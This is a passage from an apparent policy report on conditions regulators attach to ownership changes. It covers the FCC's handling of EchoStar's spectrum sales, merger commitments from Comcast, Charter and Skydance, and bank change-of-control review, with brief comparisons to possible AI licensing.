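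The FCC's review of SpaceX itself was brief. One group, Frequency Forward, petitioned the FCC to deny the sale and hold a hearing on whether SpaceX was fit to hold licenses. It alleged that the Chinese Communist Party could control or direct Musk, citing his business in China through the carmaker Tesla and testimony about possible Chinese investors in SpaceX. SpaceX answered that it had disclosed everyone who held 10 percent or more of the company and that none of them was a Chinese citizen. The FCC found no evidence that justified a hearing and noted that it had found SpaceX qualified many times before. The FCC did consider the allegations about Musk, the person in control, whereas the NRC had set aside those about Holtec's chief executive.

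Competition was also an easy question, because SpaceX would hold at most 75 megahertz in any local market. The FCC looks more closely at a buyer only when the buyer would hold about a third of the suitable spectrum, or 385 megahertz.

### The duty to use the airwaves

A company that leaves its frequency unused still prevents others from using it, so mobile licenses require their holders to build networks. EchoStar had to serve 70 or 75 percent of the people in each license area, depending on the band, by deadlines in June and October 2025. Under the FCC's rules, a holder that misses the final target automatically loses its license for that area and cannot get it back.

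SpaceX planned to rely mainly on satellites, but FCC rules did not let a license holder count satellite coverage provided under a leased mobile license toward these targets. Enough towers to meet the targets would have interfered with the satellites, because towers and satellites cannot effectively serve the same place on the same frequency at the same time. SpaceX therefore asked the FCC to waive the build-out requirements. The FCC did so, but replaced them with new ones that SpaceX had proposed after talks with agency staff.

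The main new targets are below. The signal figure is the signal's strength relative to interference and noise, and at least 95 percent of users must get the upload speed. SpaceX has to meet both targets outdoors across 90 percent of each license area.

| Deadline | Signal quality | Upload speed per megahertz | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2029 | 5 dB | 100 kbps | 70% |
| November 30, 2031 | 5 dB | 200 kbps | 80% |
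| November 30, 2036 | 10 dB | 300 kbps | 90% |

If SpaceX misses the first deadline for a license, its final deadline becomes a year earlier. If it misses the second, the final deadline becomes another two years earlier. If it misses the final deadline, it loses that license. SpaceX must also give the FCC measurements or customer data to back up its claims, using a method the FCC has approved in advance.

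The FCC called the new duties "stringent", and in some respects they are. They measure coverage by land area instead of population, so SpaceX can't skip empty areas as a phone company could, although satellites are well suited to covering those areas. They also set service quality standards. But they move the final deadline from 2025 to 2036. SpaceX submitted its proposal on the day the FCC approved the sale, four months after the formal comment period closed, so opponents had no time to respond.

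The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, had wanted the FCC to take the licenses back and auction them, arguing that EchoStar had failed to meet its build-out duties. The FCC replied that its rules did not prevent the sale of these licenses even if the holder had not finished building. EchoStar had reported finishing the work for some licenses and had asked for more time on the rest. The FCC declared all these filings moot because SpaceX would have new deadlines, so it never decided whether EchoStar had met its duties. If the association was right, EchoStar received billions of dollars for licenses it should have forfeited.

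Regulators gave up on the promised fourth national network. The FCC's waiver removed the 5G conditions from the licenses going to SpaceX. The court judgment that settled the Justice Department's case over the T-Mobile merger contained a similar obligation, and in June the department moved to end that obligation. Its lawyers told the court that "no available outcome" would let EchoStar continue as a network operator, and that selling the licenses was better for competition than bankruptcy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar Holding off on $138 Million Interest Payment* (2026). A judge agreed in July. A bankruptcy court order that month left the DISH network's abandoned radios, which one analyst put at about 24,000, to tower companies and landlords, as Neenan (2026) reported in *Tower Companies Own Thousands of Abandoned Dish Radios*.

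### A private promise stays with the seller

Liberty Latin America, a telecom company, had bought EchoStar's ground-based licenses in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands and was building a 5G network with them. EchoStar kept the right to run satellites on some of the same frequencies, and that right was now going to SpaceX. Under FCC rules, satellites have priority in these bands, so Liberty must protect them from interference and accept any they cause. Liberty said EchoStar had given up this priority when it sold the ground-based licenses, and asked the FCC to make SpaceX respect that.

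The FCC refused. It had not seen the contract between Liberty and EchoStar, but it thought the contract would make no difference. Even if EchoStar had promised to hold back its satellites, that promise would bind only EchoStar and would not "run with the license" unless the FCC changed the license itself. Liberty's duty to protect satellites does run with the license, because it comes from the FCC's rules.

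Liberty was therefore in much the same position as the testing institute that had a contract with Alder. Liberty may have had a good claim against the company that made the promise, but someone else now owned what it cared about.

### Who built the network, and who got the money

The firms that worked on EchoStar's mobile network had signed their contracts with DISH Wireless, the subsidiary that ran the network, but other EchoStar subsidiaries held the licenses. DISH Wireless told a telephone cooperative in South Carolina that it was not a party to either sale and was not entitled to any of the proceeds at closing. It also told its partners that the FCC had forced the sale and that this excused it from its contracts.

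Tower companies, fiber providers, construction firms and landlords stood to lose from the sale. As long as EchoStar had the licenses and needed a network to keep them, it had a strong reason to pay these firms. After the sale, tens of billions of dollars would go to other parts of the group, while the debts stayed with DISH Wireless, a subsidiary with a network nobody needed. A firm could win its case against DISH Wireless and still collect nothing. The companies that owned Indian Point also had few assets of their own, but they could draw on a trust fund.

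By May, at least eight companies were suing DISH, including the country's three largest tower companies, American Tower, Crown Castle and SBA Communications. Trade groups and individual firms asked the FCC to make DISH Wireless honor its contracts and to require EchoStar to put money in escrow.

EchoStar objected that an escrow condition would be illegal and unmanageable, and that FCC precedents ruled it out. It said it had already settled with hundreds of vendors and paid them hundreds of millions of dollars.

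The FCC imposed the condition anyway. It relied on its general power to attach conditions that make a transfer serve the public interest, and said it could not approve this one without the fund. It considered the case special because it had required DISH to build the network as a condition of the licenses, and the unpaid firms had built it. The FCC left the disputes to the courts, so the fund pays only firms that win a judgment or an arbitration award, or reach a settlement.

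This is a fair reason to treat these firms differently from EchoStar's other creditors, but it doesn't justify everything the fund covers. The fund includes work beyond the minimum that the license conditions required, as well as rent that tower companies would have earned in future years. The FCC dismissed the precedents in one sentence as "inapposite," without discussing any of them, and did not explain why it chose $2.4 billion. EchoStar's lawyers would have had plenty of arguments to make in court.

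Critics often complain that the FCC uses mergers to extract promises it could not demand by rule. Companies usually volunteer those promises, at least formally. EchoStar called the FCC's escrow requirement an "unprecedented involuntary escrow condition", but it still needed the approval, and it funded the trust after closing the AT&T sale.

The FCC had shown that a regulator can use its power to approve a sale to stop the seller from escaping its obligations. Courts generally make a debtor pay only after a creditor has won, when the money may already be gone, but the FCC could make EchoStar set money aside as a condition of the sale. The FCC also chose to protect the tower companies' future rent but not Liberty's network, a distinction the public-interest standard did not clearly require.

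### How the fund works

EchoStar had to put in the money within 30 days of closing the AT&T sale. One fund covers both sales. An independent trustee runs it, under terms that the FCC must approve, and pays claims in a set order:

1. The trustee pays claims of $100,000 or less as it verifies them.
2. Larger claims for money already owed, or for the cost of shutting down sites, come next. The trustee pays these every six months and divides the money proportionally if there is not enough.
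3. Claims for lost future rent and profits wait five years, and then share what is left.

Any money that remains at the end goes back to EchoStar.

A firm that files a claim gives up its right to enforce the same judgment or settlement against EchoStar and its subsidiaries. This is an easy choice for a small contractor, but a tower company that has lost years of rent has to decide whether a share of whatever money is left in five years is worth more than a judgment against a company that may not be able to pay.

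### Keeping the fund for outsiders

The fund was at risk almost as soon as it existed. DISH Wireless and DISH DBS, EchoStar's pay-TV subsidiary, filed for bankruptcy in June. EchoStar partly blamed delays in closing the AT&T sale, which closed on July 28, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* (2026). In the bankruptcy filings, the companies said that DISH Wireless owed DISH DBS $8.8 billion because of how the group had paid for the network. That debt was more than three times the size of the fund, and the companies contemplated using the fund to pay it. EchoStar's money could then have gone to another EchoStar company and its lenders, leaving nothing for the firms that built the network.

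On July 30, two weeks after the industry's trade group raised the problem, the FCC ordered that only outside firms could draw on the fund. The fund's purpose "is not realized if EchoStar pays the money to itself", the agency wrote (quoted in Neenan, 2026, *FCC: Only Former Business Partners Can Draw on Dish Trust*). EchoStar objected a month later (Neenan, 2026, *EchoStar Says Subsidiaries Should be Able to Draw on FCC Trust*).

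The original condition allowed claims from any "person or entity" with a suitable judgment or settlement, and did not explicitly exclude EchoStar's own subsidiaries. The FCC had kept the power to change the claims process, which helped the tower companies, and it still receives requests to use that power. In early November, a tower landlord asked the agency to clarify or waive some of the fund's rules, according to *Tower Asks For Waiver, Clarification Related To Echostar Fund* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

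American Tower may be the first large creditor to be paid. In November it announced a proposed settlement of $525 million, about a quarter of the $2 billion it had been seeking. It expects to receive the money from the fund by the end of the year, but the deal needs the bankruptcy court's approval and changes to the fund's procedures (RTTNews, *American Tower Reaches Proposed Settlement Of DISH Wireless/EchoStar Litigation*, 2026). The payment would leave less than $1.9 billion for the other creditors. Crown Castle alone is pursuing $3.5 billion and had made little progress in its talks with DISH (Neenan, *Dish to Settle With American Tower for $525 Million*, 2026).

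## Conditions bargained for in media and telecom mergers

Most companies offer the FCC promises of their own, which the agency writes into its decision, whereas EchoStar fought its escrow condition. In three mergers, companies promised things that no general FCC rule required. When Comcast, the country's largest cable company, took control of the television and film group NBCUniversal in 2011, it agreed to sell internet service to poor families for $9.95 a month and to air announcements about childhood obesity. Charter, another cable company, agreed not to cap its customers' data use when it bought Time Warner Cable and Bright House Networks in 2016. In 2025 the film company Skydance promised to end diversity programs at Paramount, which owns CBS, and to appoint someone to review complaints of bias in CBS's news.

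| | Comcast–NBCUniversal | Charter–Time Warner Cable | Skydance–Paramount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Rivals' access to programs, online video, cheap internet service, local news | Data caps, fees for online video companies, new broadband lines | News bias, diversity programs, local news |
| Length | Mostly seven years | Mostly seven years | At least two years for the ombudsman, otherwise unstated |
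| Monitoring | Comcast's annual reports, arbitration by rivals | Independent monitor, company reports | Ombudsman inside the company |

### How a promise becomes voluntary

While the FCC reviews a merger, the buyer has lenders and a seller waiting, so a promise that speeds up approval may be worth far more than it costs. The buyer makes an offer, the FCC asks for more, and the decision lists the result as a voluntary commitment.

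Charter offered to go without data caps for at least three years, according to a text quoted by the consumer blog Stop the Cap!, but the FCC settled on seven. The Justice Department, reviewing the same merger under antitrust law, also got seven years for its own terms where Charter had sought three (Fortune, 2016). Charter's chief executive said afterwards that the FCC's conditions were largely extensions of what the company already did (Fortune, 2016). If he was right, most of them required little of Charter at the time and mainly kept it from changing its practices later.

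When the FCC reviewed Comcast's merger, it had just adopted net neutrality rules to stop internet providers from blocking or disfavoring lawful traffic. Its chairman wanted Comcast to follow the rules even if a court threw them out, but the Republican commissioners opposed them and were reluctant to vote for a merger condition that repeated them. According to NextTV's *What Next?*, the chairman and Comcast took the provision out of the order, and Comcast put it in a letter instead. The commissioners no longer had to vote for the provision, but the FCC could still enforce it because the merger's approval was subject to the commitments in the letter. Comcast remained bound after a federal appeals court struck down the main rules in 2014.

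Skydance reversed its position on viewpoint conditions while the FCC was reviewing its deal with Paramount. In January 2025, the two companies told the FCC that any such condition would override CBS's editorial judgment and amount to an attack on the First Amendment. They were answering the Center for American Rights, a law firm that had accused CBS of political bias and later suggested an ombudsman as one remedy. On July 22, Skydance promised the FCC an ombudsman, a range of political viewpoints in its programming and "fair, unbiased, and fact-based" reporting. It also confirmed the end of Paramount's diversity programs. TheWrap's *Skydance to Eliminate DEI at Paramount, Appoint CBS News Ombudsman* reported that the review had by then lasted 250 days. The FCC approved the deal on July 24 in *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025).

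While the deal was pending, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr told reporters he was "very pleased" with the filing (NewscastStudio, *FCC July meeting 'deletes' some regulations as ownership rules review continues*, 2025). Earlier that month, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit President Trump had brought over a CBS interview (Engadget, *FCC approves Skydance's $8 billion Paramount acquisition*). In her dissent from the approval, Commissioner Anna M. Gomez accused the FCC of using its power to push Paramount into the settlement (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). The FCC said the lawsuit had nothing to do with its review. Skydance's change of mind about editorial promises is hard to explain without the pending approval, though the timing doesn't prove that the agency demanded the payment.

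### Harms that only the merger creates

The best defense of merger conditions is that some harms arise only because two particular companies combine, and a general rule may not fit those harms. Before Comcast took control of NBC in 2011, NBC wanted as many people as possible to watch its stations, whichever company delivered the signal. Comcast sold cable television in competition with the satellite companies DirecTV and DISH. Once Comcast controlled NBC, it might profit from withholding an NBC station from DISH, because some DISH customers would switch to Comcast to get the station back.

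FCC's *Applications of Comcast Corporation, General Electric Company and NBC Universal, Inc* (2011) includes a model of when this would pay. By withholding the station, the merged company loses the fees DISH pays for it and the advertising revenue from people who stop watching. It gains the profit on customers who move to Comcast. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives the share of DISH's customers, *d*, who must leave for Comcast to break even:

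*d* = [(1 − *a*) × *Ad* + *Fee*] ÷ [*s* × *q* × *P* + *Ad* + *Fee*]

*Ad* and *Fee* are the station's advertising revenue and fees per DISH customer, and *a* is the share of those customers who would stay with DISH and watch the station through an antenna. A share *q* of the customers who leave choose Comcast, which makes a profit of *P* on each. Comcast keeps a share *s* of that profit, and General Electric, its partner in the venture, gets the rest.

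The FCC kept much of the companies' data confidential, so this example uses invented figures. The station earns $2 a month in advertising and $1 in fees from each DISH customer, and a fifth of those customers would use an antenna. Half of those who leave DISH pick Comcast, which earns $50 a month on each and keeps all of it. Then *d* is 2.6 divided by 28, or about 9 percent. Comcast gains by withholding the station if more than 9 percent of DISH's customers would leave over it.

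Comcast and its partners argued that too few customers had left in past disputes of this kind for the strategy to work. They also pointed out that many people who gave up one satellite service would choose the other rather than cable. DirecTV's own survey supported the second point, and the FCC adjusted its model to reflect it. The agency still concluded that the merger would give Comcast more reason and more power to harm its rivals. The Justice Department also found that the deal would let Comcast disadvantage satellite, telephone and online competitors.

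The FCC's remedy was to let arbitrators settle price disputes between NBCUniversal and rivals. Each side submitted a final offer, and the arbitrator picked the one closer to fair market value. A rival that already carried the channels kept them in the meantime. Arbitration suits the problem well because it removes the threat of a blackout without requiring FCC officials to set the price of television channels. Comcast also had to give up any say in running Hulu, an online video service that NBCUniversal partly owned, but could keep its financial stake.

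The FCC used similar reasoning for Charter. According to StreamTV Insider, the agency found that the merger would be "harmful to the public interest" without conditions because a larger Charter would be more likely to cap data and interfere with online video. The Hill's *FCC order offers merger details on Charter-Time Warner Cable deal* explains that the company wanted to keep selling television and internet service together. The FCC therefore barred it for seven years from imposing data caps or charging companies such as Netflix to connect to its network.

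This defense is somewhat weaker for Charter than for Comcast. Any cable company that sells television has some reason to discourage online video, with or without a merger. When the FCC banned data caps at Charter, it was still studying whether the rest of the industry should be allowed to use them, as NextTV's *Charter-TWC Merger Wins FCC Backing* noted. The merger made the problem bigger, but it also gave the FCC a convenient occasion to regulate one company alone.

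### Promises far from the license

Comcast agreed to offer cheap internet service to about 2.5 million households with a child who qualified for free school lunches. The program included a computer for under $150 and was unrelated to the concern about withholding NBC. Comcast also agreed to extend its network to about 400,000 more homes, add children's programs, and air $15 million worth of public service announcements a year on subjects including parental controls and nutrition.

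The FCC counted commitments like these as benefits of the merger and weighed them against its harms. This lets the agency obtain commitments that no general rule requires, and some of them were valuable. But Comcast could have sold cheap internet service to poor families without buying a television network, so it is questionable to count the program as a benefit of the purchase.

Charter's construction duty had a similar problem. Charter had to bring high-speed internet to two million more locations, at least one million of them in places where another high-speed provider already operated (Benton Institute's *FCC Chairman Statement on Charter/Time Warner/BHN Merger*). More competition would help customers there, but the merger had not removed a competitor. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly complained that the FCC seemed to have gone "well outside the four corners of the merger application" (quoted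 in NextTV's *FCC Proposes Charter-Time Warner Cable Merger Conditions*).

The FCC found no material harm in the Paramount deal, so it counted Skydance's promises, along with $1.5 billion in new capital, as benefits rather than remedies. The company's commitments on diversity covered hiring, training, corporate sponsorships and the choice of suppliers, which have little to do with the use of a television frequency.

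The FCC was much stricter about conditions that other parties requested. Unions representing writers and Teamsters wanted Paramount to maintain a minimum amount of programming made by their members, but the FCC said the First Amendment and the Communications Act prevented it from requiring this. The unions also wanted minimum staffing at CBS's stations. The FCC replied that labor matters generally belong to other agencies and that the unions had only speculated about job cuts. Independent channels were worried about Paramount's treatment of rivals, and the FCC told them to raise industry-wide problems in rulemaking proceedings.

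The FCC then accepted promises about political viewpoints and employment that Skydance had offered two days before the agency ruled on the company's $8 billion deal. Given the timing and the size of the deal, the FCC could draw only a weak distinction between the promises Skydance offered and those the unions wanted to force on the company.

*FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*, by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposed the deal, is only partly right to call the conditions unprecedented. In 2011 the FCC required NBC to keep its news ombudsman, and it cited that decision as a precedent for the one at CBS. But the NBC ombudsman was there to protect journalists from interference by their new owners, while the CBS ombudsman reports to Paramount's president and hears complaints about the journalists.

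### Who checks

Comcast had to report on its compliance every year and publish the reports. The FCC said that breaking a condition would violate the order, and its definition of the companies included their "successors and assigns". A later buyer of NBCUniversal would therefore have taken on the conditions, unlike Birch, which took on none of Alder's promises.

Comcast's rivals were probably better monitors than the FCC. They had money at stake, they knew at once if Comcast refused them a channel, and they could start an arbitration themselves. Comcast had to send them a copy of the conditions before their contracts ran out, and it could not retaliate against anyone who used the conditions. Bloomberg, which runs a business news channel, relied on another condition to win a place beside other news channels in Comcast's lineup. Families who qualified for cheap internet service had no such procedure.

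The FCC did some of the enforcement itself. Comcast had agreed to offer and advertise internet service without a television package, with a basic speed costing no more than $49.95 a month. In 2012, Comcast paid $800,000 to settle an FCC investigation into its marketing of the service and agreed to offer it for an extra year.

For Charter, the FCC required an independent compliance monitor and regular reports, according to the Benton Institute. But the toughest enforcement came from New York's Public Service Commission, which also approved the Indian Point settlement. In 2018 it revoked its approval of the merger and ordered Charter to leave the state because the company had missed targets for extending its network there. Charter stayed, and the two sides settled the following year with new deadlines. A regulator can threaten to undo a merger after two years, but carrying out the threat is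 hard when millions of people depend on the merged company for internet service.

Paramount's promises are the hardest to enforce. In 2011 the FCC said it was making Comcast's voluntary commitments enforceable. In 2025 it called Skydance's commitments "firm and definite" and made its findings "subject to" them, but stated in a footnote that the approval "is not conditional". Carr described what the commitments would achieve "if implemented". It is unclear whether the FCC could treat it as a violation if Paramount dismissed its ombudsman early. It would also be harder to prove that CBS's reporting was biased than to check whether Comcast charged $9.95.

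The FCC has other ways to pressure Paramount. When it approved the sale, it left open a separate inquiry into whether CBS had distorted the news, and CBS's stations must periodically ask the FCC to renew their licenses. Paramount named an ombudsman, Kenneth Weinstein, a month after the sale closed in August 2025. He is a former head of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization.

Regulators also depend on what companies tell them during a review. Companies want to avoid delay, which gives the agency bargaining power but also gives them a reason to mislead it. In 2017 Securus, which provides phone service in prisons, sought approval for its sale to a private equity firm. The companies gave the FCC misleading information while pressing for a quick decision. They agreed to pay a $1.7 million penalty, and the FCC still approved the sale.

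### When the terms run out

Most of Comcast's conditions expired in January 2018. The cheap internet program was supposed to last only three school years, but Comcast extended it indefinitely in 2014 and still runs it. When it announced the extension, Comcast had just agreed to buy Time Warner Cable and needed the FCC's approval again. Comcast later abandoned the purchase, and Charter bought Time Warner Cable instead.

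NBC's Los Angeles stations are a less successful example. When NBC bought Telemundo, a Spanish-language network, in 2002, it ended up with more stations in the city than the rules allowed. The FCC gave it a temporary waiver. Eight years later NBC still had not complied, and the FCC set firm deadlines as part of the Comcast deal. A trustee would take over one of the stations and have six months to find a buyer and apply for approval. A regulator can get this kind of second chance to enforce an old promise only if the company makes another deal.

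Charter was released from several of its conditions early. In 2017, under a new chairman, the FCC dropped the requirement to build in places that already had a high-speed provider, although Charter still had to reach two million locations. In 2020, in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. FCC*, a federal appeals court struck down the ban on connection fees and the duty to offer discounted service to poor households. The FCC had refused to defend either condition on the merits. New commissioners can therefore drop conditions their predecessors imposed, or decline to defend them in court.

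In June 2020, Charter asked the FCC to end the ban on data caps two years early. The FCC had allowed for such a request in 2016, acknowledging that its ability to predict the company's market power "diminishes the farther into the future we look" (quoted in Charter 2020). Comcast's order had a broader escape clause that let the company seek relief from any condition that had become unnecessary because circumstances had changed or the burden had proved too great. Charter withdrew its petition in January 2021, so the ban lasted until May 2023. The company continued to advertise internet service without data caps after that, which suggests that competition or habit was by then part of the reason it offered uncapped service.

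Expiry dates make sense for duties based on a forecast about the video market, but less sense for a duty to guard nuclear fuel or the weights of a dangerous AI model, because the danger may be just as great after seven years.

### The argument over leverage

Harold Furchtgott-Roth, an FCC commissioner from 1997 to 2001, argued that Congress had given the agency power over license transfers and that the agency was using that power to regulate whole mergers. To make a general rule, the FCC must publish a proposal, consider comments, treat similar companies alike and defend the result in court. It can avoid most of this by getting a promise from a company that wants to close a deal. Skydance's letters, for example, arrived six months after the last round of formal comments. A company that volunteered a condition is also unlikely to sue over it, and outsiders often can't sue. In the Charter case,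 the court held that the challengers had no standing to contest the ban on data caps.

In 2016 Brent Skorup and Christopher Koopman, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, applied this criticism to speech, warning that the FCC could use merger reviews to obtain promises about programming that the First Amendment would not let it require directly. They mainly criticized decisions made under Democratic chairmen. In 2025 Gomez, a Democrat, made much the same complaint about a Republican chairman.

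The critics are right about Paramount and about much of the Comcast order. They are less convincing about the arbitration condition, which addressed a danger that the merger created and that the FCC had tried to measure. If the agency had been limited to general rules, it would have had to block the deal, accept the harm, or write a rule for every cable company because of one company's purchase.

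The FCC tried to separate the two kinds of condition in 2017, when it approved the phone company CenturyLink's purchase of the network operator Level 3. It said that conditions should be narrowly tailored and specific to the transaction. Comcast's arbitration condition would probably pass this test, while the announcements about childhood obesity would fail. Under this narrower approach, the public would also lose useful extras such as the cheap internet program, unless Congress or the FCC required them of everyone.

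The FCC did not maintain this restraint. In the Paramount decision, it repeatedly cited the CenturyLink order as authority for its legal test, but it referred more loosely to "transaction-related" conditions and said it could also rely on voluntary commitments. Congress had not changed the law in the meantime. An agency that limits its own bargaining power can drop those limits in the next case, so a legislature that wanted firm limits for AI licenses would have to put them in the statute.

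## Buying a bank: the Change in Bank Control Act and Farmington State Bank

The Change in Bank Control Act gives banking regulators much less room to bargain than the FCC has. The 1978 law lists the grounds on which an agency may refuse a buyer, so if none of them applies, the buyer can go ahead without offering anything. Regulators can still set conditions to address a particular purchase's risks. They did this, under related laws, when the chairman of a Bahamian bank bought Farmington State Bank, a tiny lender in rural Washington State. The bank broke some of those conditions in 2022, the year it took money from an affiliate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

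### Who has to give notice

The Act's 60-day notice rule applies to any "person" who wants to take control of an insured bank or a bank holding company (a company that controls a bank). A person can be an individual, a company, a trust or a group. Under the Federal Reserve's 1979 policy statement, *Change in Bank Control*, the notice goes to the Federal Reserve for bank holding companies and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, to the FDIC for other state-chartered banks, and to the Comptroller of the Currency for national banks.

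Many bank sales fall outside the Act because consent regimes in other laws already cover them. A company that wants to control a bank usually needs the Federal Reserve's prior approval under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, and bank mergers need approval under a separate law. The Change in Bank Control Act deals mainly with individuals, families and investors who buy large stakes without becoming bank holding companies.

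The 25 percent line, which applies to each class of voting shares, is absolute, and the power to direct the bank's management or policies counts as control at any percentage. Between 10 and 25 percent, the agencies presume control in two situations: the bank has registered its shares under the Securities Exchange Act, as companies listed on a stock exchange do, or nobody else will hold a larger share of that class. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that the buyer can try to persuade the agency that it will not control the bank. (New York's AI law, which only requires disclosure, sets its line for naming owners at 5 percent.)

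The FDIC also counts shares that a buyer does not yet own. It presumes that someone who buys options or convertible securities has bought the shares those instruments could be exchanged for. A lender who buys a defaulted loan secured by a bank's shares has in effect bought the shares, because foreclosing would give the lender those shares.

The Act is less strict about elections than the FCC was in the Storer case. Under the Act, shareholders who make a customary, one-time request for other shareholders' proxies need not give notice. In Storer, the FCC treated the election of a whole new board as a transfer of control.

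### Three examples

Suppose a bank has one million voting shares, all of one class.

An investor who buys 99,000 of a bank's 1 million shares holds 9.9 percent. The agency does not presume that she controls the bank, and she need not file a notice unless she gains the power to direct it in some other way, such as a contract that lets her choose its chief executive. If she later buys another 1,000 shares, she reaches 10 percent and the presumption can apply.

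An investor with 120,000 shares holds 12 percent of the bank. If the bank has registered its shares, the agency presumes that he will control it. If the bank is private, the agency presumes control only if no other shareholder holds more than he does. The presumption would therefore apply if the next largest shareholder owned 8 percent, but not if the founder owned 40 percent. When the presumption applies, the investor must either give notice or show that he won't have control.

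If three investors each buy 90,000 of a bank's 1 million shares, they hold 9 percent each and 27 percent together. None of them has to file if they are acting independently, but if they are acting in concert, the Act treats them as one person with more than 25 percent, and they must give notice before they buy. If they bought 8 percent each instead, the group would hold 24 percent and could try to rebut a presumption of control.

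Under the FDIC's rules, investors act in concert if they knowingly work together, or in parallel, to gain control of a bank. They don't need to have an agreement, which would be easy to hide. The FDIC presumes that some people are acting in concert, including close relatives (in-laws and grandchildren among them), a company and its controlling shareholder, and parties to an agreement on how to vote. For other investors, the agency has to show that they shared the goal of taking control. Three funds that vote the same way because they have similar opinions may not share that goal.

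### The review and the deadline

A notice must include the buyer's business history for the past five years, any major legal proceedings and any criminal indictment or conviction. It must also identify the source of the purchase money, including loans, and describe any plan to liquidate the bank, sell its assets, merge it or make major changes to its business or management. The FDIC sends buyers' fingerprints to the FBI and checks that the money exists. The buyer publishes an announcement in a local newspaper, and the public normally has 20 days to comment.

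The agency must consider both the company that will hold the shares and the people on whose behalf it is buying them, so a bank buyer could not keep its record out of the review by buying through a new subsidiary. At Indian Point, by contrast, the NRC set aside the record of Holtec's parent company because the subsidiaries would hold the licenses.

The 60 days begin only when the agency accepts the notice as substantially complete. The FDIC can then add 30 days at its discretion, plus two periods of up to 45 days for reasons listed in the Act, such as inaccurate information or the need to study the buyer's plans. The review of a complete notice can therefore last up to 180 days. A buyer who has heard nothing by then may go ahead.

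The Act gives the agency six grounds for disapproval. Two concern monopoly and competition. The third is that the buyer's finances or the bank's future prospects might endanger the bank or its depositors. The fourth is that the competence, experience or integrity of the buyer or the proposed managers makes the purchase against the interests of depositors or the public. The agency can also refuse if the buyer withholds required information or if the deal would harm the Deposit Insurance Fund, which protects depositors when banks fail.

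If the Federal Reserve rejects a purchase, it must notify the buyer in writing within three days and give its reasons. The buyer can then request a hearing before the agency and afterwards go to court. The hearing under this Act protects the rejected buyer, whereas at Indian Point it was opponents of the sale who asked for one.

The FDIC's internal procedures also make approval easier than disapproval. Its regional offices can clear many notices, but only headquarters can disapprove one. When disapproval looks likely, the FDIC may let the buyer withdraw, so some bad buyers probably drop out without being formally disapproved. The Federal Reserve said in 1979 that it would run the system to "minimize delays and government regulation of private-sector transactions".

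If an investor takes control of a bank without giving notice under the Act, the FDIC requires a late notice, and the usual time limits do not protect the investor. The agency can seek an injunction, force the investor to sell and impose civil fines. The Federal Reserve warns of substantial penalties for willful violations.

### Duties that need no promise from the buyer

A lenient review is less risky for a bank than for an unlicensed business, because the bank's charter, its deposit insurance and the rules on capital, lending and management stay in place after a share sale. Examiners also continue to visit, whether or not the buyer has promised anything.

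Some of the standing duties limit what a new owner can turn the bank into. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation H, a state bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System may not change "the general character of its business" without permission. The Federal Reserve's examples of such a change include becoming an internet-only bank and focusing only on subprime lending. Jayapal's proposed charters for AI companies could also carry standing duties.

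If the general rules don't cover a danger posed by a particular buyer, the agency has to write a condition into its letter of approval or non-objection, or sign an agreement with the buyer. Section 1818 of Title 12 of the US Code lets the agency issue a cease-and-desist order against a bank, or a person connected with it, for breaking a written agreement with the agency or a condition that the agency imposed in writing on an application or notice.

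A condition makes the agency's case much simpler, because the agency only has to prove that the bank or its owner did what the condition prohibited, when it might otherwise have to prove that a new line of business was unsafe. The statute also covers "institution-affiliated parties", which include controlling shareholders and anyone who has filed a change-in-control notice. The FDIC also generally requires foreign owners to accept the jurisdiction of US courts and appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

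### Index funds and promises to stay passive

The Act is hard to apply to large managers of index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so as investors put in more money, its manager can come to own more than 10 percent of a bank without singling out that bank. BlackRock, the largest manager, owned more than 10 percent of 39 community and regional banks, according to Reuters figures reported by Banking Dive. The managers vote at shareholder meetings and talk to executives, though they describe themselves as passive investors. Jonathan McKernan, a member of the FDIC's board, pointed to academic work that doubted whether they were truly passive.

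The FDIC responded with passivity agreements, in which an investor promises not to use its shares to influence the bank. Banking Dive reported that since 2019 the agency had let Vanguard and other managers certify for themselves that they would not help select directors at banks where they held 10 percent or more. On December 27, 2024, Vanguard signed a stricter version, the FDIC's *Investor Passivity Agreement* (2024).

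The new agreement requires Vanguard to file a notice under the Act before its funds and affiliates together reach 15 percent of any class of a bank's voting shares, or any single fund reaches 10 percent. Vanguard may not seek a board seat, propose directors or file a shareholder proposal. It may not try to influence the bank's lending, dividends, prices or choice of staff, or threaten to sell its shares to sway the bank's decisions. Any business it does with the bank must be ordinary and on market terms.

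The agreement also lets the FDIC check Vanguard's compliance. Vanguard must list every bank in which it holds at least 9 percent, so the agency can see a stake before it reaches the 10 percent threshold. It must keep detailed minutes of its meetings with bank executives and directors for seven years, audit its own compliance annually and hire an outside auditor every third year. The agreement states that it is enforceable under section 1818, and Vanguard accepted that it was an institution-affiliated party for that purpose. Otherwise, the FDIC might have had to argue over whether the statute applied to Vanguard, because Vanguard denied that it controlled the banks and had avoided filing notices.

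This is a clever compromise, because the FDIC obtained enforceable duties without first proving that Vanguard controlled a bank. Its weak point is that Vanguard may still vote on shareholders' proposals and discuss them with management. A bank's chief executive probably listens carefully to a shareholder with 12 percent of the votes, and it is hard to say when discussing a proposal becomes an attempt to influence the bank's policy. The minutes help only if FDIC staff read them. Either side can end the agreement with 120 days' notice, but Vanguard would then face the ordinary presumption of control again.

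BlackRock did not sign when Vanguard did. The FDIC first gave it until January 10, 2025, then extended the deadline to February 10 after BlackRock called the original date unrealistic and asked for March 31. BlackRock hoped to wait for the Trump administration, according to *BlackRock and Vanguard own huge amounts of bank shares* (del Castillo, 2025). BlackRock and the FDIC were still negotiating on February 12, according to *BlackRock hopes to end dispute with FDIC over bank stakes* (Johnson and Brush, 2025).

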